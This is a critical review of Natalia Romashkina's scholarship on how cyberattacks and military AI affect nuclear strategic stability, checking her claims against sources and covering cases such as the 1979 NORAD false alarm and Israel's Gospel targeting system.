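# Natalia Romashkina on AI, information security and strategic stability

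## Who Natalia Romashkina is and what the publications cover

Natalia Romashkina is a Russian political scientist who studies how digital technology affects the danger of war between nuclear powers. Romashkina works in Moscow at the Primakov National Research Institute of World Economy and International Relations (IMEMO), part of the Russian Academy of Sciences. The publications run from a 2008 book on the theory of strategic stability to a 2026 chapter on military artificial intelligence. Most of them argue that attacks through computers and networks make nuclear war more likely, that states should agree to limit such attacks, preferably at the United Nations, or both.

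### Posts

Romashkina belongs to IMEMO's Center for International Security, whose researchers cover arms control, missile defence, non-proliferation and regional conflicts. *Information Technologies and International Security* (Romashkina, Markov and Stefanovich, 2023) lists Romashkina as head of the center's Information Security Problems Group. IMEMO used the same title in a 2024 news item, *Article by Natalia Romashkina in the "International Affairs" magazine*, about a 10 August 2024 article on resuming the strategic stability dialogue.

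In *Strategic Review 2025*, which went to print in January 2026, Bogdanov, Dobreva and colleagues (2026) instead list Romashkina as a senior researcher in the Department for Disarmament and Conflict Resolution Studies. This probably doesn't reflect a change of job, because in March 2026 the staff page for IMEMO's *Group of Information Security Problems* still listed Romashkina as head, and the institute files that page under the disarmament department. The group's only other member is Victor Mizin.

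Romashkina holds the Russian degree of candidate of political science, roughly a PhD, and the title of professor. *Natalia Romashkina*, a profile by the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a Moscow think tank, also lists Romashkina as a corresponding member of the Academy of Military Science. *Nataliya Romashkina*, an undated and possibly old entry in the economics database RePEc, attributes 41% of Romashkina's affiliation to IMEMO and 41% to the Higher School of Economics in Moscow. The rest is split among the military academy, the nuclear research university MEPhI, and MGIMO, the foreign ministry's university.

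### The nuclear and digital vocabulary

Nuclear deterrence rests on the threat of retaliation. A state has little reason to strike first if it expects its opponent to fire back even after being hit. In an English-language article for the Russian International Affairs Council, Romashkina explains that during the Cold War "strategic stability" meant relations that removed the incentive for a nuclear first strike. Romashkina's own definition is wider and includes the absence of any large-scale war.

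For the threat to be believable, leaders must learn of an attack in time and get an order out to their forces. In early warning systems, satellites detect the heat of missile engines at launch, and ground radars later track the warheads. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile fired from closer in takes much less, so leaders may have only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real.

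Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and communications through which leaders receive that warning, decide whether to launch, and pass orders to missile crews, submarines and bombers. Russian authors often write of an "automated combat control system", which Romashkina equates with the Western abbreviation C3, for communications, command and control. Such a system must prevent any launch without a valid order while ensuring that every valid order gets through, and these requirements are in tension. Romashkina worries most about an erroneous authorised launch, which meets both requirements. In such a launch, the people entitled to give the order follow the rules but act on false information.

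Russian and Western computing terms differ in scope. Western governments mostly speak of cybersecurity, meaning the protection of computers, networks and the data on them. Russian officials speak of information security, which also covers the content of messages, such as propaganda or a foreign campaign to turn a population against its government. Alexei Arbatov, the arms control scholar who wrote the foreword to the 2023 book, attributes the difference to Russian and Chinese fear of outside influence on public opinion.

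Romashkina takes a definition of international information security from a Russian state policy document. It describes a condition of the global information space that rules out destructive or illegal action against a country's critical information infrastructure, which a Western reader would recognise as cybersecurity. This condition also rules out any violation of the rights of individuals, society and the state "in the information sphere", a phrase broad enough to cover a hostile news broadcast. This breadth is a problem for anyone who wants a treaty, because a treaty has to define what it bans. Alexei Markov, one of Romashkina's co-authors, concedes in the same book that states interpret threats in the information sphere differently for political reasons, which makes a precise definition impossible.

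Romashkina notes that official Russian documents avoid the word "cyber", although the country's technical standards use it freely. The UN uses "information and communication technologies", or ICT, which she describes as an accommodating phrase adopted on Russia's initiative. So an "ICT attack" in her texts is usually what Western authors call a cyberattack.

### From the 2008 book to the 2023 book

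Romashkina wrote about the theory of strategic stability before information security, which first appears in the titles of Romashkina's publications in the 2010s. The 288-page Russian book *Strategic Stability in the Modern System of International Relations* (2008) treats stability as a property of the whole military and political system, and Romashkina was still citing it for that definition in 2023. In 2016 Romashkina and Andrei Zagorsky, a historian who now heads IMEMO's disarmament department, edited an English volume, *Information Security Threats during Crisis and Conflicts of the XXI Century*, which shares its title with a Russian volume IMEMO published in 2015. The two also edited a Russian collection in 2016 on information security in military and political relations between states.

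Romashkina then connected the two subjects in several articles. In *Информационная безопасность как часть проблемы обеспечения стратегической стабильности* ("Information security as part of the problem of ensuring strategic stability"), Romashkina (2018) observed that many states now regard information and cyberspace as a field of military confrontation alongside land, sea, air and near-earth space. The greatest concern there is the security of nuclear command systems. In *Global Military Political Problems in International Informational Security*, Romashkina (2019) called for international mechanisms to govern such threats and pointed to the rules of state behaviour that Russia was promoting at the UN.

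Other articles show how broad the Russian idea of information security is. Romashkina and O. V. Peresypkina wrote about psychological influence during the crisis in Ukraine and its lessons for Russia. *Проблема информационного суверенитета России в условиях нового стратегического противоборства* ("The problem of Russia's information sovereignty in the new strategic confrontation") (Romashkina, 2019) is about a state's control over its own information space. A 2023 article with V. Chumanskaya covers the same subject for both Russia and China.

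In 2020 Romashkina, Markov and Dmitry Stefanovich published a 98-page Russian monograph, *International Security, Strategic Stability and Information Technologies*. Its successor, the 111-page English book of 2023, includes some material from after 2020, such as a UN report of March 2021, the nuclear tension over Ukraine in 2022 and 2023, and the US cybersecurity strategy of March 2023. Much of the rest is older. The book's table of threats to military facilities cites the 2020 monograph, as does a list of states with ballistic missiles that still includes "Serbia and Montenegro", a union that dissolved in 2006. The supercomputer rankings stop at June 2020. Readers who want current figures should check the date of the underlying source.

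The front matter assigns each part of the book to one author:

| Part | Author | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 1 | Romashkina | International information security, the UN talks, Russian law |
| Chapter 2 | Markov | Flaws in software |
| Chapter 3 | Stefanovich | Supercomputers |
| Section 4.1 | Romashkina | Strategic stability in the digital era |
| Section 4.2 | Stefanovich | ICT and nuclear deterrence |
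| Section 4.3 | Markov | Attribution: finding out who carried out an attack |

The introduction and conclusion are not credited to any individual, but the conclusion ends with a list of possible arms control measures that matches, almost item for item, the list in Romashkina's article for the Russian International Affairs Council. Attribution is less clear than the table suggests, since Markov and Romashkina had co-written a journal article on the subject in 2022.

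Romashkina's first chapter ends with a domestic argument that has little to do with nuclear weapons. She regards Russia's information security doctrine as a statement of principles and argues that the country also needs a strategy, with stages, targets, funding and legal checks on the results. She wants the Russian state to possess the full technological chain "from the processor to the final software", so that it no longer depends on foreign suppliers.

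Markov, a professor of information security at Bauman Moscow State Technical University, begins chapter 2 by pointing out that an operating system with its applications may contain tens of millions of logical branches, far more than any tester can follow. Testers cannot exhaustively check even a trivial routine. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers allows 2^64 combinations of input, which would take about 585 billion years to check at one per second (the book misprints this as trillions). Flaws will therefore always remain, and an attacker needs only one. Markov concludes that nobody can reach an acceptable level of trust in a program without reading its source code.

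Companies fear that inspectors will steal their code or leak its weaknesses. Markov proposes a "clean room" on the developer's premises, where outside experts examine the code under the supervision of the developer's security staff and take nothing out with them. If they find a flaw, the developer must fix it or go without a certificate. This protects well against theft, but less well against an inspector who remembers a flaw and reports it to a government, which is the main worry between hostile states. Markov also proposes a non-disclosure agreement with penalties, but that would hardly deter an intelligence service. The evidence is also thin in places. For the charts comparing methods of finding flaws, Markov cites only the experience of Echelon, a Russian software-testing organisation, which gives outsiders little to check.

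Stefanovich, a researcher at the same IMEMO center as Romashkina, treats supercomputers in chapter 3 as a military asset. Nuclear powers that no longer test their warheads simulate them on supercomputers, which armed forces also use for weapons design and weather forecasting. Russia was well behind in the June 2020 ranking of the world's 500 fastest machines, with two against China's 226 and the United States' 113. The faster Russian machine ran at about 6.7 petaflops (a petaflops is a thousand trillion calculations per second), compared with 415.5 for the Japanese leader. The ranking understates Russian capacity by an unknown amount, because it includes no Russian military machines and the nuclear weapons center at Sarov publishes little about its own.

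In their joint introduction, Romashkina and her colleagues infer from such gaps that the lagging side might start a conflict before it falls further behind, or that the leading side might strike to make its advantage permanent. They give no example of a gap in computing power pushing a state towards either course. Stefanovich more modestly recommends that Russia keep building its own machines, from imported as well as domestic parts, and enter its defence supercomputers in national rankings so that experts can estimate its capacity properly. The chapter still places machines that run at a thousand petaflops in the near future, although the American Frontier computer passed that mark in 2022, a year before the English edition came out.

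### Reception, dialogues and the annual review

The PIR Center, a Russian think tank on nuclear non-proliferation, reviewed the book in April 2024 under the title *United Nations VS Hackers*. The review is favorable and mostly descriptive. The reviewer commends the book's attention to the vulnerability of strategic weapons, a topic that ICT researchers "sometimes do not give enough importance to", and recommends its proposals for UN control of ICT weapons to specialists. The reviewer most praises the clear account of attack methods and countermeasures, the many diagrams and the statistics on software vulnerabilities, which are largely in Markov's pages. The reviewer calls those statistics up to date, although many of Markov's examples come from 2018 and 2019. The reviewer raises no objections to the book and doesn't examine Romashkina's central claim about nuclear risk.

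Romashkina has also presented the argument to American specialists. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, included an article by Romashkina on ICT and strategic stability in its report *U.S. Russia Military to Military Dialogue*, according to IMEMO's *Article by Natalia Romashkina in the Stimson Center Report*. Another IMEMO notice, *Nataliya Romashkina made a report on the International seminar*, records a talk at a Moscow meeting on Russia and the United States in cyberspace, held by the Russian International Affairs Council and the EastWest Institute, an American organisation. These are exchanges between experts, and neither notice mentions any official negotiation resulting from them.

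In Russia, Romashkina contributes to the annual review of international security that IMEMO and MGIMO publish jointly and Arbatov edits. The third issue, *Strategic Review 2025*, was published in Russian and English with a print run of 300 copies. It includes a chapter by Romashkina and Stefanovich on artificial intelligence in military affairs, alongside chapters on Ukraine, the American "Golden Dome" missile defence project and the rivalry between the United States and China. Unlike the 2023 book, their chapter has no separate credits for each section, so its claims belong to both of them.

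## The theory that digital technology makes nuclear war more likely

Romashkina uses "stability" in roughly its engineering sense, in which a stable system returns to equilibrium after a disturbance. In their 2023 book, she and her colleagues apply this to the whole military and political system of states. The system has strategic stability if it stays free of large-scale war for a given period, even though destabilising factors constantly disturb it.

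The Cold War definition is narrower and covers only the incentives for a nuclear first strike. In *Cyber Factors of Strategic Stability* (2020), Pavel Karasev, who also works at IMEMO, traces the agreed version to a joint statement that the United States and the Soviet Union adopted on 1 June 1990. Both he and Romashkina consider the definition still relevant, though she wants to add to it.

The two definitions differ in how they treat accidents. Suppose neither Russia nor the United States has anything to gain by attacking, but a computer fault convinces one of them that missiles are on the way, so it launches its own. Their relations were stable until the launch under the 1990 definition, but under Romashkina's, a system in which that could easily happen was never very stable. She needs the wider definition because she worries most about launches on false information.

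It is also harder to apply than the 1990 version, which an analyst can test by comparing arsenals and asking whether each side could still retaliate after the other's best strike. Nobody can know in advance whether a decade will pass without a large-scale war. Romashkina also doesn't say how big a war has to be to count as large-scale, so it is unclear whether the war in Ukraine, already under way when the English book came out, counts as a breakdown.

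Because the definition includes a period of time, the natural measure is a probability. The following numbers are invented for illustration and are not Romashkina's. If the chance of a breakdown is 1% every year, independent of other years, the chance of getting through ten years without one is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%. At 2% a year, it is about 82%. Over fifty years, the figures fall to about 61% and 36%. So if ICT doubled even a small yearly risk, the chance of a breakdown over a lifetime would rise substantially.

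Romashkina writes of a "necessary and sufficient" level of stability and calls for common criteria, above all quantitative ones, for assessing it. She complains that Russia and the United States stopped discussing such criteria in the mid-1990s because Washington saw no need for them. But she gives no formula, scale or threshold in section 4.1 of the book, where she sets out the theory, in her article for the Russian International Affairs Council, or in *Impact of ICT on the Level of Strategic Stability* (Romashkina, 2022), her contribution to the Stimson Center report. If she has published a measure, it is most likely in the 2008 monograph, but she doesn't apply one to ICT in these later texts.

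History would not be enough to determine the yearly risk either. More than one state has had nuclear weapons since 1949, and the 77 years without a nuclear war since then are compatible with both invented figures. A period that long without one would happen about 46% of the time at a yearly risk of 1%, and about 21% of the time at 2%.

In the 2022 paper Romashkina concedes that Russia and the United States have no common understanding of the term "strategic stability". Russian authors also differ. Stefanovich (2021), in *30+ лет стратегической стабильности* ("30+ years of strategic stability"), uses it for relations in which the possibility of a large-scale armed conflict between great powers is minimal. Karasev points to a Russian-Chinese statement of 2016 that extended the term from nuclear forces to international security in general. A wider definition gives Russian diplomats grounds for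 putting missile defence, space and ICT on the same agenda as nuclear warheads.

### Twelve destabilising factors

In section 4.1 Romashkina lists twelve features of the modern world that, in her view, threaten stability. They fall into five groups.

| Group | Factors |
|---|---|
| World order and treaties | The end of the two-bloc system and the rise of China; the erosion of arms control treaties; the spread of missiles and nuclear weapons |
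| Doctrine | Nuclear doctrines that lower the threshold for use; NATO's readiness to invoke collective defence after an ICT attack |
| Weapons | American missile defence; powerful non-nuclear precision weapons; nuclear and conventional weapons on the same platforms; low-yield nuclear weapons |
| Space | Anti-satellite weapons that use ICT; the militarisation of outer space |
| Psychology | The loss of the fear of nuclear war |

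It is clear how some of these factors could lead to war. If a country has missile defences, its opponent may fear that it would strike first and then intercept the opponent's few surviving missiles. If a country keeps nuclear and conventional missiles on the same platforms, an enemy who detects a conventional launch may mistake it for a nuclear one. Other factors have weaker support. Romashkina illustrates the spread of nuclear missiles with a table of 39 states that have ballistic missiles, but 30 of them have no nuclear weapons of their own.

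The list is also one-sided in places. Romashkina attributes the erosion of treaties to American withdrawals, including withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but doesn't mention that the United States justified leaving by accusing Russia of deploying a missile the treaty banned. She is right that treaties have eroded, and the erosion has continued since the book came out. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026.

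To support her claim that the fear of nuclear war has been lost, Romashkina cites one essay by Dmitri Trenin, who then headed the Carnegie Moscow Center. In another essay published that week, *Strategic Stability in the Changing World*, Trenin (2019) counts psychology among the things that helped to prevent war. Trenin's judgement is that of an experienced analyst, but Romashkina offers no polling or other measurement of the fear. She has also changed the claim. In her article for the Russian International Affairs Council, she says that "Western society and its political elites" have lost their fear, but in the book she drops the word "Western".

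Her claim about how ICT relates to the other factors varies too. In the Council article she writes that all the destabilising factors "are due to the development of ICTs". Two sentences later she says only that the destructive use of ICT enhances each of them. In the 2023 book she keeps the weaker claim, writing that cyber threats "aggravate, complicate, deepen, amplify, and modify" problems that have always existed.

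The stronger version may be a mistranslation. The article also exists in Russian, and the English text has at least one other likely mistranslation. It defines strategic stability as "a state of the world", while the book calls it "a state of peace", and the Russian word *mir* can mean either "world" or "peace".

The stronger claim is wrong. Computers did not cause China's rise or the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and low-yield nuclear weapons are older than computer networks. The weaker claim is plausible for some factors. For example, an ICT attack that blinded a satellite would make it harder to tell a conventional launch from a nuclear one. But Romashkina mentions ICT in her descriptions of only three of the twelve factors: NATO doctrine, anti-satellite weapons and the militarisation of space. She doesn't explain in the book how ICT makes treaty erosion or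 low-yield warheads a bigger problem.

### Nuclear weapons that might not work

Romashkina then describes three problems that ICT creates for strategic stability. One is that an ICT attack might disable or destroy nuclear weapons. She says governments could respond to this vulnerability by cutting their arsenals or by building more sophisticated and better protected weapons. She thinks the second is more likely and expects it to lead to an arms race.

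In section 4.2 of the book, Stefanovich shares this fear but is somewhat more hopeful. He accepts that an attacker could in theory use cyberweapons for a disarming strike. But he thinks awareness of this risk helps stability, because it gives states a reason to protect their nuclear control networks against interference from any source.

The two authors disagree less than they seem to, because they have different purchases in mind. A new missile threatens other countries in a way that a better protected communications line does not. It therefore matters whether frightened governments mostly buy weapons or protection, but neither author gives figures. In the 2022 paper, Romashkina also argues, more hopefully, that although ICT raises the risk of nuclear war, it makes the powers aware that they are equally vulnerable, which eventually pushes them to compromise.

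Stefanovich thinks some protective steps carry risks of their own. A state that feared losing its top command could let lower-ranking commanders order a launch. This would make its weapons harder to paralyse, but more people could then act on a false alarm. He also describes how espionage alone could start a war. Intruders can use nearly identical software for spying and sabotage, and once inside a system they can swap a harmless program for a destructive one. A defender who finds an intruder in a nuclear network therefore can't tell whether to expect spying or sabotage, and in a crisis might retaliate with more than a cyberattack.

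Stefanovich thinks an attacker could hardly reach combat units through public networks unless somebody had broken every rule by connecting them. He takes tampered components and people with physical access more seriously. He also defends the old equipment that journalists mock, such as the floppy disks in American nuclear systems, because few attackers can do much with it. Karasev agrees that old, isolated, purpose-built systems are hard to attack, but warns that modernisation is removing this advantage.

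In *Cyberweapons* (2019), Vassily Kashin, a China specialist at the Russian Academy of Sciences, argues that a successful first attack on a country's control systems could cause panic, and that its leaders might launch a counterstrike while they still could. Human agents add to the danger because they can carry malicious software into systems with no outside connection. Kashin's example is Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, reportedly with the help of someone inside. If intelligence services start recruiting people for such work, he expects regular bouts of suspicion among the major powers.

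Kashin also raises a danger that Romashkina's three problems leave out. Better processing of intelligence data could reveal where mobile missile launchers and perhaps submarines are hiding. A country that knew this could hope to destroy them before they fired, without hacking anything. This threatens stability in the 1990 sense more clearly than most of Romashkina's examples do, because it gives one side a direct incentive to strike first.

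### Erroneous authorised launch

Romashkina next discusses the erroneous authorised launch, which she calls in the book the most serious threat, "though still unlikely". She had put it more strongly in the Council article, writing that the danger that ICT could influence a decision to use nuclear weapons exists "not in theory but in fact".

She begins with attacks that give a country's leaders bad information. An attacker might cause an early warning system to report missiles that don't exist, so that leaders believe they are under attack. Or the attacker might interfere with the communications that link commanders to their forces. Leaders would then see very little, and might take the silence for the start of an attack. The attacker might also work under a "false flag", so that the victim blames another country.

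Leaders then have even less time to decide, because they spend some of their few minutes doubting their own equipment. Romashkina argues that the threat of losing military systems discourages the search for alternatives to force and makes it harder for opponents to signal their intentions. A crisis that might have escalated slowly, with chances to stop at each step, reaches the nuclear stage sooner. Finally, the leaders decide that they must fire before they lose the ability, and safeguards against unauthorised use don't stop them because the order is authorised. Romashkina adds that military AI would increase these threats.

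Romashkina writes only in general terms that both countries have had technical failures and human errors that could have led to a launch. A well-documented case closely matches the start of her account. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado displayed a large Soviet missile attack. The United States put bomber crews on alert and sent up interceptor aircraft. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Data for a simulated attack had got into the live warning system.

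The false alarm supports Romashkina on one point: false data inside a computer can reach the people who advise on nuclear war and look convincing to them. But the officers could check independent sensors, which contradicted the screens. An attacker who wanted to cause a launch would have to deceive several systems at once or cut off the means of checking. That is much harder than planting one false report, though less deception might be enough in the middle of a crisis, when leaders already expect an attack. The false alarm happened without an attacker, decades before Romashkina's book, which fits her claim that ICT attacks aggravate an old problem.

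She points out that reducing the chance of a mistaken launch becomes more critical as missile forces move to digital communications. Her evidence is out of date, because Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces are still "expected to be fully digital by 2020" in the 2023 English edition.

One remedy she suggests is quantum cryptography, in which the two ends of a line exchange encryption keys using particles such as photons. An eavesdropper who measures the particles disturbs them, which the users can detect. Romashkina calls it the only encryption with strictly proven strength. This is an overstatement, since Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that a much older method, the one-time pad, is secure. More importantly, encryption only protects messages in transit. It wouldn't stop a warning computer from accepting false data and transmitting it securely, as happened in 1979.

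### Nuclear threats against ICT attacks

The remaining problem Romashkina identifies is the use of nuclear weapons to deter ICT attacks on military and other critical infrastructure. She says it "looks purely theoretical" so far, although she expects the nuclear and information spheres to become more entangled.

Stefanovich's next section suggests that this had stopped being theoretical some years earlier. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States counted attacks on its nuclear forces, their command systems or their warning systems among the "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" that might lead to a nuclear response. Russia's 2020 principles on nuclear deterrence allow nuclear use after an attack on critical state or military sites, if the damage would undermine Russia's ability to retaliate. The text doesn't specify ICT attacks, but Stefanovich reports that Russian experts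 widely agree it covers them. He finds no such threat in China's public documents, and deliberate ambiguity in France's position. He finds nothing to suggest that Britain counts ICT attacks among the extreme threats its nuclear weapons are meant to deter.

Such threats might deter attackers from interfering with nuclear command systems. They also create a new way for a nuclear war to start, and because attacks are hard to attribute, the retaliation could hit the wrong country. Stefanovich proposes that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty begin with a joint statement that they understand the consequences of such interference and want to avoid anything that looks like it. He doesn't expect a quick breakthrough.

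Kashin describes a deliberate version of the same danger, between the United States and China. Chinese military planners see information technology as both the main strength and the weak spot of the American military. If China used cyberweapons as part of a devastating non-nuclear strike on American forces in the Western Pacific, the United States might respond with nuclear weapons. Kashin also thinks that whichever side fell behind in cyberweapons might threaten nuclear escalation as its last means of deterrence. Better early warning would not prevent these scenarios, because they don't depend on anyone misreading a warning.

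### How good is the evidence?

Romashkina writes in the Council article that over 30 states have offensive cyberweapons. She attributes the number to "expert estimates" without naming the experts or saying what counts as a weapon. Even an accurate count would be a poor measure of nuclear risk, because breaking into an office network is far easier than interfering with a missile force. Karasev thinks that even a small country could become a great cyber power, but he says that a really destructive attack takes a team of specialists, long preparation and models of the specific target. He cites an estimate from the security company Kaspersky that Stuxnet cost $100 million to develop.

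In section 4.1, Romashkina writes that in June 2018 investigators detected cyber interference with an American military satellite for the first time. She says the security company Symantec found that hidden code in the control software had allowed attackers to change the satellite's orbit and intercept sensitive data. She cites a story by the Russian news agency TASS.

Symantec's own account, *Thrip* (2018), is quite different. It describes an espionage campaign launched from three computers in China. An alert at a telecoms operator in Southeast Asia in January 2018 led Symantec to several other victims, including a satellite communications operator it doesn't name. The hackers had looked for and infected computers there that ran software for monitoring and controlling satellites. Symantec inferred that they might want to disrupt as well as spy. It did not report that any satellite's orbit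 was changed or that any military satellite was involved.

News reports from the time agree with Symantec. In a Reuters story, *China-based campaign breached satellite, defense companies*, Menn (2018) adds that the researchers could not say what communications, if any, the hackers had taken. In Firstpost's version of the story, the hackers "could have changed" the satellites' positions. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Cyberattack on satellite communications companies* (2018) also describes a change of orbit only as a possible result. Symantec reported an intrusion that could have moved a company's satellites, but somewhere between that report and Romashkina's book, this turned into a claim that hackers had moved a military satellite. Karasev is more careful, though he dates the discovery to 2017. He says that the hackers may have been after disruption as well as espionage, and concludes that early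 warning satellites could be at risk too.

The corrected account of the incident still gives the theory some support, since outsiders did reach computers that control satellites. But these were communications satellites, and it is an inference that outsiders could also reach the heavily guarded systems that detect missile launches.

Karasev has better evidence of weakness in military systems. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported critical vulnerabilities in almost all the major weapons programmes that underwent operational testing between 2012 and 2017. Officials told *The New York Times* that the affected systems included the new Columbia-class submarines and the planned replacement for the Minuteman III missile. Testers found these flaws while the weapons were still in development, so the findings don't show that an enemy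 could break into the systems of forces now on duty.

It is harder to say whether any of this has raised the probability of nuclear war. In a 2023 article on the control of cyberweapons, Romashkina observes that experts now recognise dangers they used to discuss only in theory. That is evidence of growing concern, but experts can agree that a danger exists without knowing how large it is. Karasev is more cautious. He writes that nobody has experience of the new technologies in nuclear command and control, so any assessment of their impact "can only be hypothetical". He thinks AI has equal potential to strengthen or weaken stability, since better analysis of sensor data could help a country recognise a false alarm. Istomin (2022), in *Innovation Mirage*, complains more generally that warnings about destabilising new weapons rarely have a solid theoretical basis. Romashkina does have a theory,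 and her account of how false information could lead to a launch is believable, but she doesn't estimate how likely this was before ICT attacks became possible or how likely it is now.

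## The survey of military AI in use and in development

Most of Romashkina's earlier work is about what an enemy could do to a country's military computers. In *Strategic Review 2025*, the annual volume by Bogdanov and colleagues, she and Stefanovich examine how artificial intelligence in those computers can help the country that owns them. They survey AI on the battlefield and then in nuclear forces, and conclude that it could strengthen nuclear deterrence if states oversee it internationally or at least cooperate.

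The survey relies on open sources, citing American defence news sites, Russian news agencies, newspapers of the Russian defence ministry, the journal *Military Thought*, a Pentagon directive and manufacturers' announcements. Such sources can establish that a programme exists and what its owners want people to believe about it, but not how well a weapon works or, often, how much of the work AI does. For instance, the survey quotes the company Auterion on how well its drone computer copes with jamming, but cites no independent test. It also calls the United States the leader in autonomous weapons, based mainly on a Pentagon policy document from January 2023, although countries that publish their rules tend to seem more advanced than those that keep them secret.

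### On the battlefield

The authors define AI as research into systems that simulate and replace human thinking, together with its practical results. They apply even this broad definition loosely, including vehicles they describe as remote-controlled, such as the American MUTT and the tracked THeMIS. They also attribute THeMIS to a German company, though its maker is Estonian, and mix up two Russian robots, the Uran-6, which clears mines, and the Uran-14, which fights fires.

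The most valued feature of autonomous vehicles is the ability to carry on, or return to a set position, after losing contact with the operator. Auterion's Skynode S, a small computer that fits inside Ukrainian-made drones, uses computer vision to guide a drone to its target when jamming has cut off satellite navigation. American and Russian companies are also developing "loyal wingmen", uncrewed aircraft that accompany piloted fighters.

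In a drone swarm, each aircraft follows a few simple rules, such as keeping its distance from its neighbours and matching their speed, so the group moves in coordination without anyone steering it as a whole. The American military flew 103 small Perdix drones this way in October 2016. The survey's newer example is an Iranian news agency's statement from June 2025 that Iran had launched dozens of attack drones at Israel. This example is weaker because the survey includes no evidence that the drones coordinated with each other.

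Decision-support software combines intelligence from many sources, simulates possible moves and recommends one. Project Maven, an American system that analyses drone video, is the best known of the authors' examples. They also describe a control system that Lockheed Martin, L3Harris and Alphabet are developing for the US Air Force. If an enemy destroyed some command centres, the software would automatically build a new chain of command from the rest. The authors cite no source for this capability, though it would matter a great deal in a nuclear war.

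### The Gospel

The survey's one detailed case is the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), which the Israeli military uses to select targets in Gaza. Romashkina and Stefanovich acknowledge that they are guessing at its data sources. Brumfiel (2023) gives a fuller account in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, written for the American broadcaster NPR. Several AI programs collect and sort intelligence, which probably includes phone messages, satellite images and drone footage. The Gospel then recommends a target to a human analyst, who decides whether to pass it on to the forces.

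The paper dates the system's use from 2023, but Israel had already tried it in the 2021 Gaza conflict, where it supplied about 200 of the 1,500 targets struck. An American group that studied the trial found that the training data was flawed because the Israeli military had kept examples of what its analysts accepted as targets, but not of what they rejected. The system therefore had little chance to learn to recognize innocent buildings that resemble targets. Brumfiel could not establish whether the military has since fixed this.

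Romashkina and Stefanovich also write that the Gospel contains data on 30,000 to 40,000 suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They may be conflating two systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes the Gospel as a tool that lists buildings and other structures, while a separate program called Lavender scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Lavender apparently learns the traits of people the military already suspects and looks for others who share them, and these traits could be as innocent as changing phones often. However, the distinction between the two systems isn't entirely clear, since Brumfiel's sources say the Gospel's possible targets include individual fighters.

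According to the paper, AI identifies 3,000 to 15,000 targets a month, which the commander on duty then reviews. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so one reviewer working around the clock would receive a target about every 14 minutes at the lower figure and every 3 minutes at the higher one. Ten reviewers working in parallel could spend ten times as long on each target. The paper doesn't give the number of reviewers, so its figures make hasty review plausible but don't prove it.

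They attribute the range only to "various sources". The lower end matches a figure from Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli armed forces. The Jewish Press (2024) quotes him as saying that the system produced 100 new targets a day in 2021. The upper end may come from a count of 15,000 targets struck in the first 35 days of the war, reported in Al Majalla's *A look at Israel's AI-generated 'mass assassination factory' in Gaza*. If so, the authors have confused targets that Israel bombed with targets that AI suggested. Breaking Defense (2024) reports 29,000 bombed targets in Gaza over four months. Tal Mimran, a Hebrew University lecturer who has worked on targeting for the Israeli government, gave Brumfiel a much lower estimate of the AI output, about 200 targets in 10 to 12 days.

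| Source | What it counts | Targets per 30 days | One every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimran, in Brumfiel | AI suggestions | 500–600 | 72–86 minutes |
| Kochavi, in The Jewish Press | AI suggestions, 2021 | 3,000 | 14 minutes |
| Breaking Defense | Targets struck, first four months | about 7,000 | 6 minutes |
| Al Majalla | Targets struck, first 35 days | about 13,000 | 3 minutes |

More direct evidence about the review is conflicting. IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean policy institute in Barcelona, cites media reports of a perfunctory check lasting less than a minute. But RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, from a British defence think tank, points out that military lawyers must sign off on every target, even when there are hundreds in a day. Both accounts could be true, because a lawyer can sign hundreds of approvals without studying any for long. Human Rights Watch adds that people tend to trust automated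 recommendations too much, sometimes even when other information contradicts them. The pace was higher still in the 2026 war on Iran, where AI was reportedly part of American targeting. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) estimates about 1,000 targets a day in the war's first days.

The paper's casualty figure is wrong. To rebut Israel's claim that the system limits harm to civilians, the paper states that more than 50,000 civilians had died in Gaza by May 2025. Its source is a TASS story reporting the Gaza health ministry's total of more than 52,500 deaths, which doesn't separate civilians from fighters. The Russian text has the same error, so it didn't come from the translation. The ministry's total has since reached 73,001, according to PBS.

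Civilian deaths were still very high. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, documented more than 6,000 civilians likely killed in the first month. But the death toll is a poor measure of the software's accuracy, because many strikes didn't come from the Gospel and commanders may knowingly approve an attack that will kill civilians. RUSI's analysts argue that Israel has near-complete knowledge of conditions at each target, including how many deaths to expect. If they are right, much of the toll reflects what commanders were willing to accept and could have happened even with perfectly accurate AI.

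### AI in nuclear forces

Romashkina and Stefanovich consider nuclear and missile forces the most sensitive place to use AI. They list five purposes:

- better early warning of a missile attack
- nuclear command and control that is harder to disrupt, in peace or war
- better patrol routes for aircraft, mobile missiles, ships and submarines
- planning strikes, adjusting target lists and estimating whether weapons would get through enemy defences
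- more efficient logistics

They cite no sources for the list and don't distinguish systems in service from planned ones. They do name some American projects, including software from the company Anduril that will connect old and new parts of the US early warning network.

They think the greatest danger is that AI could help one country track another's nuclear forces in real time. The Russian version shows that targeting "for nuclear weapons", the phrase used in English, means strikes on the missiles, aircraft and submarines that carry nuclear weapons, not helping nuclear weapons hit their targets. Kashin raised this danger in 2019.

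Large constellations of satellites can supply far more images than people could examine, and AI can search them quickly. An attacker also needs weapons that arrive before the target moves. Suppose a satellite spots a missile launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour, then loses it. After five minutes the launcher could be anywhere within an area of about 35 square kilometres, and after 30 minutes the area grows to about 1,250 square kilometres. Continuous tracking would shrink the search area further. The authors therefore think that AI would be truly destabilising only if combined with weapons that can quickly reach even the most remote patrol areas.

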